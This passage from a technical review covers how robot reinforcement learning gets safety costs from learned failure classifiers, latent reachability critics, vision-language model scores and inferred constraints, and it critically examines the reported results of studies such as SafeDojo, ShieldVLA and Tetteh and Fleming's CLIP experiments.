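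$$V(z)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for action $a$. With the discount $\gamma$ close to 1, $V(z)$ is roughly the worst margin that the robot will encounter if it does its best to avoid failure. A negative value means that even its best effort will fail.

Designers can use either model in constrained training by assigning a cost of 1 wherever its output is negative. This cost marks the failure set if the model is $\ell(z)$, and an estimate of the backward reachable tube if it is $V(z)$.

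SQRL, an earlier method that Nakamura and colleagues use for comparison, estimates risk instead:

$$Q(z,a)\leftarrow c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,Q(z',a').$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the classifier reports a failure and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the next action. A failure that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has a risk of $\gamma^k$. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and $k$ is 45, the risk is about 0.1, the same as for a 10% chance of failing now. A threshold on this risk therefore can't separate how likely a failure is from how soon it will happen.

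### How one wrong verdict spreads

Suppose an arm can pick up the bag safely by its open end or yank it up by the closed end. If it yanks the bag up by the closed end, nothing can then stop the sweets from falling out. The classifier returns −1 for failure and +1 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that the first term of the update for $V$ is negligible.

| State | Correct value | Classifier misses the spill | False alarm on the safe grasp |
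|---|---|---|---|
| Bag lies untouched | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Arm holds the open end | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Arm has yanked up the closed end | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sweets are sliding out | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sweets lie on the table | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If the classifier misses the spill, perhaps because the sweets are the same colour as the table, the critic also rates the two states before it as safe. The critic's update assumes the robot takes the best available action, so when a failure is labelled safe, every state that leads to it looks safe too. The false alarm about the safe grasp spreads less, because the arm can avoid the grasp by leaving the bag alone, but the robot can't do its job without that grasp.

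A spill remains visible in later images, which limits the effect of missing it in one. If the classifier misses the first image of the spill but recognises the next, the critic still gives the first a negative value. A brief knock against someone's hand may not show in later images, so missing it once could be enough to make the whole approach look safe.

If every margin is off by at most $\epsilon$, the value is also off by at most $\epsilon$, because it depends only on the margin at the worst moment. Unlike the error in a total cost, this error does not grow with the number of steps. The value can still be badly wrong if the classifier mistakes a failure for a safe state, since a margin of +1 instead of −1 is off by 2.

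The world model also introduces errors. In a simulated driving test, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model only on cars that drove straight or turned left. The critic then classified states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to avoid the obstacle. The simulator had labelled the images correctly, but the world model had never learned that right turns were possible. Nakamura and colleagues leave open how errors in the world model, classifier and critic combine.

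### Toppling blocks and spilling sweets

Nakamura and colleagues use the critic in a safety filter that they add to a finished policy. At each step, the world model predicts the result of the action that the policy proposes. If the critic's value for the predicted state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out that action. Otherwise, it takes the action that a separate safety policy recommends.

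In their simulated block task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but not to knock them over. The simulator labelled failures from the blocks' angles, which the robot could not read. In one recorded run, the critic's value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not report a failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

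The policy had learned with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled them in 18 of 50 runs without the filter and in 10 with it.

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

SQRL used the same world model and classifier, so the classifier alone doesn't explain the difference. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because each method had only 50 runs.

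For the test with a real bag of Skittles, the team recorded 1,300 trajectories. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150. The lead author labelled the failures by hand, marking the frame from which the rest of the trajectory counted as a spill. This took about 2.5 hours, or 7 seconds per trajectory. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could do this labelling instead.

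They then trained a policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end. The bag's opening was sealed, so the demonstrations included no spills. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs and often lost most of the contents. The filter reduced this to 4 of 15 runs, three of which spilled only a single sweet. A better policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

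The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder captured the similarity between the bags, but the world model had not learned how the new ones move. Other methods penalise unfamiliar states to deal with such cases.

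### Choosing an encoder for the classifier

Most of these systems start with a pretrained vision encoder, a network that has already learned to summarise images. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five such encoders in simulated tasks, using failure labels from the simulators. They either kept an encoder frozen or fine-tuned it, which means they continued to train it on the safety task.

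In one task, a better failure classifier led to a worse safety filter. A humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. Two versions used the encoder DINOv2, one with separate features for every patch of the image and the other with a short summary of the whole image. After fine-tuning, the classifier with patch features matched the simulator's labels better, with a correlation of 0.617 against 0.449. But the filter with patch features allowed an average of 4.62 unsafe steps per episode, compared with 0.42 for the summary. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the patch features give the critic too many numbers to learn from.

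Fine-tuning usually reduced violations, and increased them for only 2 of 18 combinations of encoder and task. But in a driving task from Safety-Gymnasium, five of the six fine-tuned filters also made the car reach its goal less often. With the R3M encoder, violations fell from 73 to 49 steps per episode, while success fell from 86% to 32%.

### Smoothing the boundary

A yes-or-no classifier can also make the critic abrupt. Its margin may stay near +1 until the sweets are almost out and then jump to −1, so the critic gives similar values to gentle and rough movements until it is nearly too late. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, prove a link between the two. If $L_\ell$ and $L_V$ are the steepest slopes of the margin and the value, and $L_f$ is the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states, then

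$$L_V\le L_\ell\,\max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}.$$

A smoother margin therefore lowers the limit on how steep the value can be. The proof requires $\gamma L_f<1$, so with a discount of 0.995, one step can increase the distance between two states by at most about 0.5%. Contact can easily violate that condition, since a slight difference in how a gripper touches a block may determine whether the block falls. The team acknowledges this and uses the theorem as motivation rather than as a guarantee for their robot.

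Adding a gradient penalty to the training loss smooths the margin. The penalty applies when the classifier's slope differs from a small target at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states, and it needs no further labels. In a simulated driving task labelled by the simulator, the largest jump in the margin between two steps fell by 86%, from 1.2 to 0.17, while the classifier's accuracy stayed about the same.

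A smoother value also allows a gentler filter. The new filter samples thousands of actions, discards those that would lower the value too quickly, and picks the remaining action closest to the one the robot was about to take, instead of switching to the safety policy. The team tested it on the bag of sweets from three starting positions, with 20 trials each, using the same kind of safe-or-failed labels as the earlier study.

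| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusts the action, without gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusts the action, with gradient penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but two did so by stopping the robot in the runs that would otherwise have ended in a spill. The results also depended on the critic's training data. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe movement, the robot spilled sweets in 20% of trials with the gentler filter when the filter's critic had been trained only on the safety policy's actions. That training data included few of the actions that an ordinary task requires.

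### Specifying a failure with an image

These classifiers learn one definition of failure. If the owner of a robot wants to protect a different part of the table tomorrow, the designers have to train a new classifier and critic. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify the failure with an image while the robot is working. The margin becomes

$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\cos(\tilde z,\tilde z_c),$$

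where $z_c$ is the latent state of the user's image and the tildes mark versions of the latent states that a further network, the projector, has transformed. The more similar the current scene is to the image, the lower the margin. During training, the critic treats random images from the recordings as failures, so it learns to handle many possible constraints.

A threshold on the margin determines what counts as too similar. To set it, Agrawal and colleagues take pairs of images that should count as similar and apply the ranking method that Feldman and colleagues used for recorded errors. The resulting guarantee limits how often the margin misses a failure, but it does not cover the critic's errors.

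The projector is essential. In a simulated driving task, the critic classified 48% of unsafe states as safe when it used the world model's own latent states, but only 8% when it used the projector. The team trained the projector on similarity scores, which they computed from the car's true positions in simulation and from the pixel coordinates of objects in the real test.

In that real test, an arm swept chocolates across a table while avoiding a region shown in the user's image. Over 30 recorded sweeps with different constraints, less than 2% of states were closer to the forbidden arrangement than the limit allowed. For comparison, the team trained three ordinary filters for three fixed regions. AnySafe recognised the danger when the user's image showed a place between two of these regions, but none of the three ordinary filters did.

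The projector learned only how far apart objects are, although an image seems able to express any harm. If the user showed the system a photograph of a broken cup, it would probably avoid the cup's position and ignore the breakage. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their claims to constraint images that the world model saw in training.

### Training on predicted collisions

In the studies above, the learned critic filters the actions of a policy that is already trained. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead uses a learned cost to train a vision-language-action model (VLA) inside a video world model. For each starting image, the VLA proposes 16 trajectories and the world model generates video of the results. One classifier scores the task's progress from this video. A second, the safety head, predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. Its inputs are the world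 model's current latent state and the proposed actions, not the generated video.

The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Training compares the 16 trajectories with one another, favours those with higher reward and lower cost, and updates the multiplier as usual, with a budget of 0.2. Averaging only the highest values prevents the harmless steps in a long trajectory from diluting a dangerous moment. But a short, hard blow can still stay within the budget. If the contact probability is 1 for three steps and 0 for the rest, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19.

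The collision labels came from the simulator's contact checks on 1,500 trajectories for each group of four tasks, half with collisions. The researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations for each real task, so no real robot had to hit anything to provide training data. They compared their method with SafeVLA's, which learns from costs the simulator reports directly. An episode counted as a safe success if the robot completed the task without touching the obstacle.

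| Test | Safe success, SafeVLA's method | Safe success, SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, obstacles placed as in training | 45.00% | 53.25% |
| Simulation, obstacles in new places | 49.50% | 49.62% |
| Five real tasks, 10 trials each | 36% | 70% |

The simulated improvement came mostly from completing more tasks. Averaged over the 16 tasks with familiar obstacle positions, SafeDojo's robots avoided collisions in 72.8% of episodes, compared with 71.3% for SafeVLA's method. With obstacles in new places, SafeVLA's method was slightly better, at 75.9% against 73.8%. The real-robot result is more impressive, but with 10 trials per task, chance could have affected it a lot.

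After training, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this does not prove that the robot meets a limit on real collisions. The cost counts only contact with obstacles and ignores how forceful the contact is.

### Recognising danger without knowing what to do

Researchers often judge a safety classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. SafeDojo's safety head reached 0.91 to 0.97 on imagined data. However, a classifier can have a high AUROC even if its scores don't help a robot choose between actions. Suppose it gives every action a danger score of 0.9 when the arm is next to a wine glass and 0.1 when the table is clear. These scores separate dangerous scenes from harmless ones very well, but they don't indicate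 which action would move the arm away from the glass.

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested this with VLAs on simulated household tasks. At each of 46,202 decisions used for training, the policy proposed 16 short movements. The simulator ran all of them and labelled each safe or unsafe, mostly with the limits that Fan and colleagues used in SafeVLA-Bench. Bolla then trained six critics on these labels.

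Across all decisions in the test data, the five critics given the proposed movement had an AUROC between 0.778 and 0.864. A sixth critic, given only the state of the scene, also reached 0.864. When comparing movements proposed at the same moment, the first five had an AUROC of only 0.551 to 0.560. Where the policy's first choice was unsafe but at least one alternative was safe, the best critic picked a safe movement 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random pick.

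The critics may have had too few useful examples. Only 1,641 of the training decisions, or 3.6%, included both safe and unsafe movements, and all came from one policy. Retraining on increasing amounts of such data slightly improved the critics' ranking but didn't detectably improve their choice of safe movements. Bolla's results therefore don't rule out that a critic trained on many more such decisions could choose well.

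Small errors about the scene also impair the choice of a safe action sooner than the detection of an unsafe one. When the simulator was given object positions with a median error of 2.35 millimetres, Bolla still detected unsafe first choices with an AUROC of 0.95, but its success at picking a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61%. Errors of a few millimetres matter here partly because SafeVLA-Bench limits the movement of other objects to 5 millimetres.

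For constrained training, this weakness matters most when the algorithm compares actions from the same state. A critic that gives all these actions the same cost can still teach the robot to stay away from the wine glass, but not how to move once it is near the glass. SafeDojo's training could also amplify small errors. It divides the cost differences among the 16 trajectories by the spread of the costs, so if all 16 are about equally dangerous, random differences between the predictions count as much as real ones would. The safety head's high AUROC measures detection across many scenes, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

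A robot may not need to rank many actions if it has a reliable escape movement. Bolla's filter, which used the simulator to predict the outcome of each movement exactly, raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the main benchmarks. For the VLA π0.5, a simpler version ignored the policy's other proposals and tried only two short movements, lifting the gripper or lifting it away from the nearest object. Its safety rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on one set of tasks and within 3.5 points on another. But the simpler version still relied on exact predictions to decide when lifting was safer than carrying on.

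## Vision-language models as a source of costs

A classifier can recognise only the kinds of failure that someone has labelled. A vision-language model (VLM) has learned from images and text to link many dangers to words, so a designer can describe a danger instead of collecting examples of it. For the table-clearing arm, the description might be "a glass is about to hit a hand". The designer can then use the model to measure how well each camera image matches the description, or ask it questions about the image.

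### Scoring an image against captions

CLIP, a VLM from 2021, turns an image into a list of numbers and a caption into another list of the same length. The cosine of the angle between these two vectors measures how well the image and the caption match. The designer writes a set $P$ of captions that describe safety and a set $N$ that describe danger. For an image with vector $x$, the scores are

$$s_+=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t\in P}\cos(x,t),\qquad s_-=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t\in N}\cos(x,t),\qquad m=s_+-s_- .$$

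The margin $m$ should fall as danger grows. A designer can use $s_-$ as a cost, or set the cost to 1 whenever $m$ drops below a threshold.

Tetteh and Fleming examined such scores on a simulated racing car. Four of their captions describe safe driving, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely". The other four describe danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They convert the margin into a confidence between 0 and 1,

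$$\kappa=\big|\,2\,\sigma(100\,m)-1\,\big|,$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. If an image scores 0.27 on the safe captions and 0.25 on the dangerous ones, the margin is 0.02 and the confidence is 0.76. A margin of −0.02 gives the same confidence, because $\kappa$ measures how clearly one set of captions wins but not which one. On images from the car's own camera, the safe captions win 99% of the time, so a drop in confidence nearly always means a smaller margin.

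### Asking a model about the image

A generative VLM can answer questions in words. The simplest version asks whether the image shows a danger and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. *ShieldVLA* instead divides the judgement into rubrics, which are short questions that the model answers with a number from 0 to 1. Each level has a description, such as an obstacle that dominates the image. These are the rubrics for a small wheeled robot, with invented scores for one image:

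| Rubric | Question | Weight | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Heading | Is the robot moving towards it? | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Contact | Is the robot touching it, or about to? | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Occlusion | Is part of it hidden? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance | How little room is left to get around it? | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

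The total, $\rho$, is 9.4 out of 19. A calibration step turns it into a safety margin, $\hat\ell=-(a\rho+b)$, which is negative for unsafe images. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is −4, the margin is −0.7, so the image counts as unsafe.

The method still needs a label for every episode, though not for every step. To fit $a$ and $b$, it gives each image the label of its episode, much as RLSF gives each step the label of its segment. Because only these two numbers are fitted, the labels can move the threshold but can't correct the VLM's assessment of danger.

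Separate rubrics make errors easier to trace. When the total ranks a safe image as more dangerous than an unsafe one, a larger VLM is given both images and proposes a new rubric that would have distinguished them. For the wheeled robot, it proposed "obstacle edge proximity" and "obstacle overlap". These largely repeat the existing proximity and contact rubrics, so the share of points for questions about closeness rose from 10 of 19 to 19 of 28.

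Some of the household rubrics require information that an image can't show. For the blind-spot rubric, the VLM must judge whether the robot hit something it had seen earlier, but the VLM receives only the current view. In SafeVLA's count, blind spots and corners made up almost all of the cost, so this gap could matter a lot. The published household prompt also begins with a statement that the simulator has detected a violation, which makes false alarms more likely if the same prompt accompanies safe images.

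A designer can also ask a VLM about pairs of objects. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) first ask a VLM whether a robot should refuse a task. If the robot should proceed, the VLM names pairs of objects that are dangerous together and the positions to avoid, such as a cup of water above a laptop. The system then locates the objects from depth measurements and builds a risk field around them that steers the robot's movements. A designer could use the same field as a training cost. The VLM would only have to supply the fact that water damages laptops, and the depth camera would supply the distances.

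### A danger signal before the crash

A camera may show a barrier long before a contact cost rises above zero. In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, argued that CLIP could supply the missing warning. In one recorded run of the racing car, the danger score rose several steps before the collision. They added its average to the multiplier update:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_1(\hat J_C-d)+\eta_2(\bar c_{\text{vlm}}-\tau)\big).$$

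Here $\bar c_{\text{vlm}}$ is the average danger score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a reference level of 0.5. The policy also received a small reward bonus, multiplied by the confidence $\kappa$, for images that matched the safe captions.

The first results were promising. On the racing track, five runs averaged a return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5, within the budget of 25. Ordinary constrained algorithms had almost no return. In MetaDrive, a simulator with road traffic, Tetteh and Fleming counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the budget. In medium traffic, catastrophes fell from 41% to 26% of episodes.

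Their September study, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, undermined most of this. The logged return on the racing track included the bonus from CLIP. For five runs with the same logged return of 31.8, the return from the task itself was 0.06. None of the 1,000 test episodes on the track completed any of the route's seven stages. Across six training methods, the average cost correlated at 0.978 with the distance driven, so a low cost mostly meant that the car had hardly moved.

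The new term in the multiplier update was also far too small to matter. The average danger score was 0.624, so with a weight of 0.01 the term came to about 0.001, while the difference between the measured cost and the budget was typically about 15. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the training records without the term, the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036. A larger weight would not restore the early warning, because an average over thousands of steps doesn't show when the danger appeared. Such a term can act like a change in the budget.

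The early rise itself was not confirmed either. In 360 racing episodes, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* tested whether CLIP's scores were higher 1 to 40 steps before a contact. All 96 AUROC values were below 0.5, which means that the scores tended to be lower before contact, even the danger score, which should have been higher.

The benefit in traffic also moved from one setting to another. The table gives the share of catastrophic episodes without and with CLIP's scores:

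| Traffic | June, without | June, with | September, without | September, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The method helped only in medium traffic in June and only in hard traffic in September. The September tests used more episodes per run and kept the traffic fixed, which may explain part of the difference. Chance probably explains some of it too, since training the same configuration a second time changed the catastrophe rate in hard traffic by 8.2 percentage points. Some of the September improvement may come from cars that did very little. With CLIP's scores, 28.6% of episodes in hard traffic had no cost and a low return, compared with 5.2% without them.

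Neither set of tests measured performance on new roads. The June study presented its test scenarios as unseen, but the simulator wraps scenario numbers around after 10,000, so test scenario 10,007 was the same as training scenario 7.

### What the caption score responds to

For their October study, Tetteh and Fleming trained racing policies without CLIP, recorded their driving, and scored the images afterwards. Because the score could not influence the policies, any change in the score before a crash had to come from what the camera showed.

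The main analysis covers three policies, 180 episodes and 130 contacts, each preceded by at least 20 steps without contact. For each contact, Tetteh and Fleming compared the preceding steps with a contact-free moment in the same episode. They also matched moments by the distance and direction of the nearest hazard and by the time left before the car would reach it. For about 20 steps before contact, the confidence was lower than at the comparison moments. Matching reduced the difference only slightly, from 0.160 to between 0.131 and 0.153.

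So the score contains some information about coming contacts. But as the crash approached, it stayed at about the same low level, whereas a hazard detector should have responded more and more strongly. Tetteh and Fleming suspected that the score fell because the view no longer looked like a racing car on a track, which all eight captions describe in some way. A car that has turned away from the track may soon hit something, even if no barrier is in view yet.

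Tetteh and Fleming used the distance to the nearest hazard to tell the two explanations apart. The drop before contact was 1.37 standard deviations when the hazard was far away and 0.34 when it was close, and the uncertainty interval for the smaller drop included zero. The drop was also larger when there was no hazard ahead of the car, though that result comes from only eight episodes. They did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

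They then rescored the same images with different captions in place of the four safe ones:

| Captions | Change before contact, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The original safe captions | −0.53 |
| The same captions with "not" added | −0.51 |
| Nonsense about the car, such as a racecar made of cheese | −0.36 (interval just includes zero) |
| Unrelated scenes, such as a bowl of fruit | +0.44 |

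Captions describing unsafe driving produced almost the same signal as captions describing safe driving. Of the original danger captions, the signal for the one about a car off the track fell clearly before contact, while the signals for the two that mentioned only collisions did not clearly change.

The strongest evidence comes from removing the contrast between safety and danger. Tetteh and Fleming averaged all eight captions into a single score, which measures only how well an image matches what the captions have in common. Over nine policies, this score kept 73% of the margin's drop before contact. The contrast still added something, since the original split gave the third-largest drop of the 70 ways to split the eight captions into two groups of four.

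The signal also depended on the camera. Across ten racing policies, it was clear from the driver's view but not from three outside cameras that showed the same moments. In another task, where the hazards are flat discs on the floor, only the overhead cameras worked. In MetaDrive, the standard overhead view gave no signal before any of 416 contacts. Tetteh and Fleming found no rule that predicts which camera will work, so a designer has to test each new combination of task and camera.

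Better captions or a better model can fix part of the problem. In the smaller CLIP model, safe and dangerous captions were as similar to each other as the safe captions were among themselves, so both scores fell together before contact. The danger score rose with a larger CLIP model, or with two short labels that differed more. The distance and negation tests used only the smaller model, so the larger one may detect the hazard itself.

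### Replacing the score with a constant

To see whether CLIP's score improves a policy by following the image, Tetteh and Fleming trained policies in hard MetaDrive traffic with four versions of the reward bonus and tested each for 200 episodes:

| Confidence used in the bonus | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 10 | 0.281 |
| CLIP's confidence for the current image | 10 | 0.192 |
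| Always 0.850 | 15 | 0.176 |
| CLIP's confidence from a different episode | 15 | 0.210 |

The constant reduced catastrophes at least as much as CLIP's real confidence did. A designer who compared only the first two rows might have concluded that CLIP's confidence was helping the policy avoid other cars. A bonus at every step may instead have increased the reward for continuing to drive without a serious failure, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

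The constant and the real score differed by 0.016, but the experiment had too few runs to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The size of the improvement from the constant, 0.106, is also uncertain because it is below 0.133, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect. The constant version may also have kept a little visual information. If the bonus still had its September form, the policy received the constant multiplied by the safe-caption score for the current image.

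The confidence changed only the reward in these runs, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about a VLM score used as a cost. A designer can test such a cost the same way, by replacing the score at every step with the average and training again. In episodes of fixed length, a constant cost adds the same total whatever the robot does, so any gain in safety that remains must come from something other than the images, such as a tighter effective budget.

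### Rubric scores in ShieldVLA

*ShieldVLA* uses a VLM's scores as its safety signal. It trains the same kind of safety critic as Nakamura and colleagues, which predicts the worst future safety margin. Training improves only safety when the critic predicts a failure, and only the reward otherwise. The trained robot doesn't need the VLM.

Costs on the five tasks were 21% to 74% lower than with SafeVLA's method. The average reduction was 47%, not the 57% that the paper reports. The share of episodes that reached the goal without a violation rose by 13 percentage points.

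The rubrics account for only part of the improvement, because the training method changed too. On four of the tasks, the paper also tested the new method with a simple contact signal of +1 when safe and −5 in a collision. An episode again counts as a success only if it has no violations.

| Task | Cost: SafeVLA | Cost: contact signal | Cost: rubrics | Success: SafeVLA | Success: contact signal | Success: rubrics |
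|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot finds a ball | 14.6 | 2.80 | 6.90 | 34% | 31% | 54% |
| Household navigation | 1.82 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 59% | 65% | 68% |
| Household fetching | 8.98 | 7.14 | 5.50 | 34% | 60% | 49% |
| Arm reaches past a cylinder | 13.4 | 1.20 | 3.50 | 34% | 25% | 45% |

With the contact signal alone, the new method had a lower cost than SafeVLA on every task. Switching to rubrics reduced the cost further in the two household tasks but more than doubled it in the other two. Rubrics more clearly improved task success, which was higher on three of the four tasks. A contact signal stays flat until the collision, which the paper suggests makes the training method switch to safety too early.

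The rubric scores were not very accurate. On difficult images of the wheeled robot shortly before contact, a VLM with 2 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, and gave all five rubrics the same score on each image. A version with 8 billion parameters reached 0.512, or 0.608 with the two extra rubrics. Yet the robot trained on the smaller model's scores did about as well, with a cost of 7.59 and a success rate of 56%, as the one trained on the larger model's scores, which had a cost of 6.90 and a success rate of 54%.

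This resembles the test with a constant, and the result is similar. The small model may have separated easier images well enough to be useful, or the training method may not depend much on the scores. In household navigation, the small model had an AUROC of 0.539 and the larger one 0.548. Those figures are harder to interpret because every image had the label of its whole episode, so even a model that judged every single image correctly would have scored below 1.

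### Early warnings in three robot settings

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (November 2026) used recordings of real robots to test whether VLMs can warn of danger. The recordings contain 34,912 images from a robot among people indoors, a TIAGo robot avoiding obstacles indoors, and a robot in outdoor crowds. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, received the latest 2 to 32 images and classified each situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In half of the tests, they also received data on the robot's motion and the distance to obstacles.

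Qwen had the highest accuracy, at 73.4%, but always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%. No model in any configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe images, about 15 of 1,419. Part of this may be because the labels and the prompt defined "unsafe" differently. The labels depended on distances of 35 to 60 centimetres, while the prompt described contact or extreme closeness and gave no distances. A model that called a person half a metre away "potentially unsafe" would have missed the label without being badly wrong.

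The study counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning and checked its timing before 86 unsafe events. A useful warning had to leave the robot enough time to react and brake, but not come too much earlier than that. The limit on how much earlier ranged from 1 to 5 seconds. In two configurations, InternVL warned before 84 of the 86 events. But even with the 5-second limit, the best configuration gave a useful warning before only 19 events, or 22%. Its warnings came too early for 49 events and too late for 11, and it gave no warning for the other 7.

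A model that warns most of the time will warn before nearly every event. The two configurations with the best coverage classified only 54% and 57% of the images correctly, far fewer than the program that always answers "safe", so they probably raised many false alarms. A training cost based on these models' "unsafe" answers would miss almost every hazard, while one based on "potentially unsafe" answers would make the robot keep away from people who are in no danger. Filtering the answers by confidence would help with Qwen, which was usually more confident when it was right, but not with InternVL when that model was given only long series of camera images, because it was then more confident when it was wrong.

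All the models in these tests are small, and larger ones may judge danger better. In ShieldVLA's household navigation task, the correlation between the rubric scores and the real cost of an episode rose from 0.09 with a 2-billion-parameter model to 0.27 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Before training a robot with a stronger model, designers can test the model on recorded images, including some where the hazard is far away or the prompt contradicts the image.

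## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers a cost from detours like the one around the guest's hand. If a demonstrator passes up a more rewarding route, something probably forbids it. The method requires the task's reward to be known, because otherwise a detour could just as well mean that the longer route is more rewarding.

### Eight steps where six would do

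The table is divided into 21 square cells. At each step, the arm moves one cell up, down, left or right and loses one point of reward. It has to carry a glass from S to a tray at G. A guest's hand rests on cell c, but the algorithm has no information about the hand.

```
Row 3    ?   ?   ?   ?   ?   ?   ?
Row 2    o   o   o   o   o   o   o
Row 1    S   a   b   c   d   e   G
```

The person first moves the glass up to row 2, then carries it along the cells marked o and down to the tray. That takes eight steps, while the straight route along row 1 takes six. The cells in row 2 must be safe, since the person used them. At least one of the five cells from a to e must be forbidden, but the demonstration doesn't show which, so all five are suspect. Row 3 stays undecided because any route through it takes at least ten steps, so the person had no reason to go there even if it is safe.

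In a second demonstration, the person moves along a and b, goes up and over c, and comes down to d and e. This path also takes eight steps, but it shows that a, b, d and e are allowed, so c must be the forbidden one of the five. Row 3 is still undecided.

This assumes the person wanted the shortest safe route. If they used row 2 out of habit, the algorithm has inferred a hazard that doesn't exist.

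### Finding every unsafe set that fits

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, write this logic as an integer program. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Then

$$\sum_{z\in\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\in\text{better trajectory}}O(z)\ge 1,$$

with one condition for every demonstration and one for every better trajectory that the person could have taken but didn't.

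The first demonstration at the table leaves 12 cells open, so there are 4,096 possible unsafe sets. The condition $O(a)+O(b)+O(c)+O(d)+O(e)\ge1$ removes only 128 of them. With both demonstrations, eight cells are open and the condition shrinks to $O(c)\ge1$, which removes half of the 256 remaining sets. Because a condition on fewer cells removes a larger share of the sets, Chou and colleagues change only a short piece of a demonstration at a time. If a better trajectory differs from a safe one in a single cell, that cell must be unsafe.

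Finding the better trajectories is the hardest part for a real robot, because they have to respect its dynamics and motor limits and still reach the goal. The method starts with one such trajectory and changes it by a random amount in a random direction, as long as the result is still better than the demonstration. Repeating this produces a varied sample. The method then marks each open cell as safe in turn, and if the program no longer has a solution, that cell is certainly unsafe.

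In a test on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area, there were about 34 million possible unsafe sets at the start. The better trajectories narrowed them down far more than the safe cells did alone:

| Demonstrations | Sets left, using safe cells only | Sets left, using better trajectories too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

People rarely take the best route, so a trajectory slightly better than the one they demonstrated may still be safe. In an experiment where people steered a car in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if it beat the demonstration by more than 10%. Below that, the probability that it was unsafe was proportional to the improvement, so a 5% improvement gave a probability of one half. The learned map had the largest error of all their experiments.

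### The constraint that best explains the demonstrations

When several unsafe sets fit, the designers need a way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume that a person follows a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ with probability

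$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)}$$

if $\tau$ avoids the forbidden set $C$, and never follows it otherwise. The number $\beta$ measures how closely the person sticks to the most rewarding options. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all trajectories that avoid $C$, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

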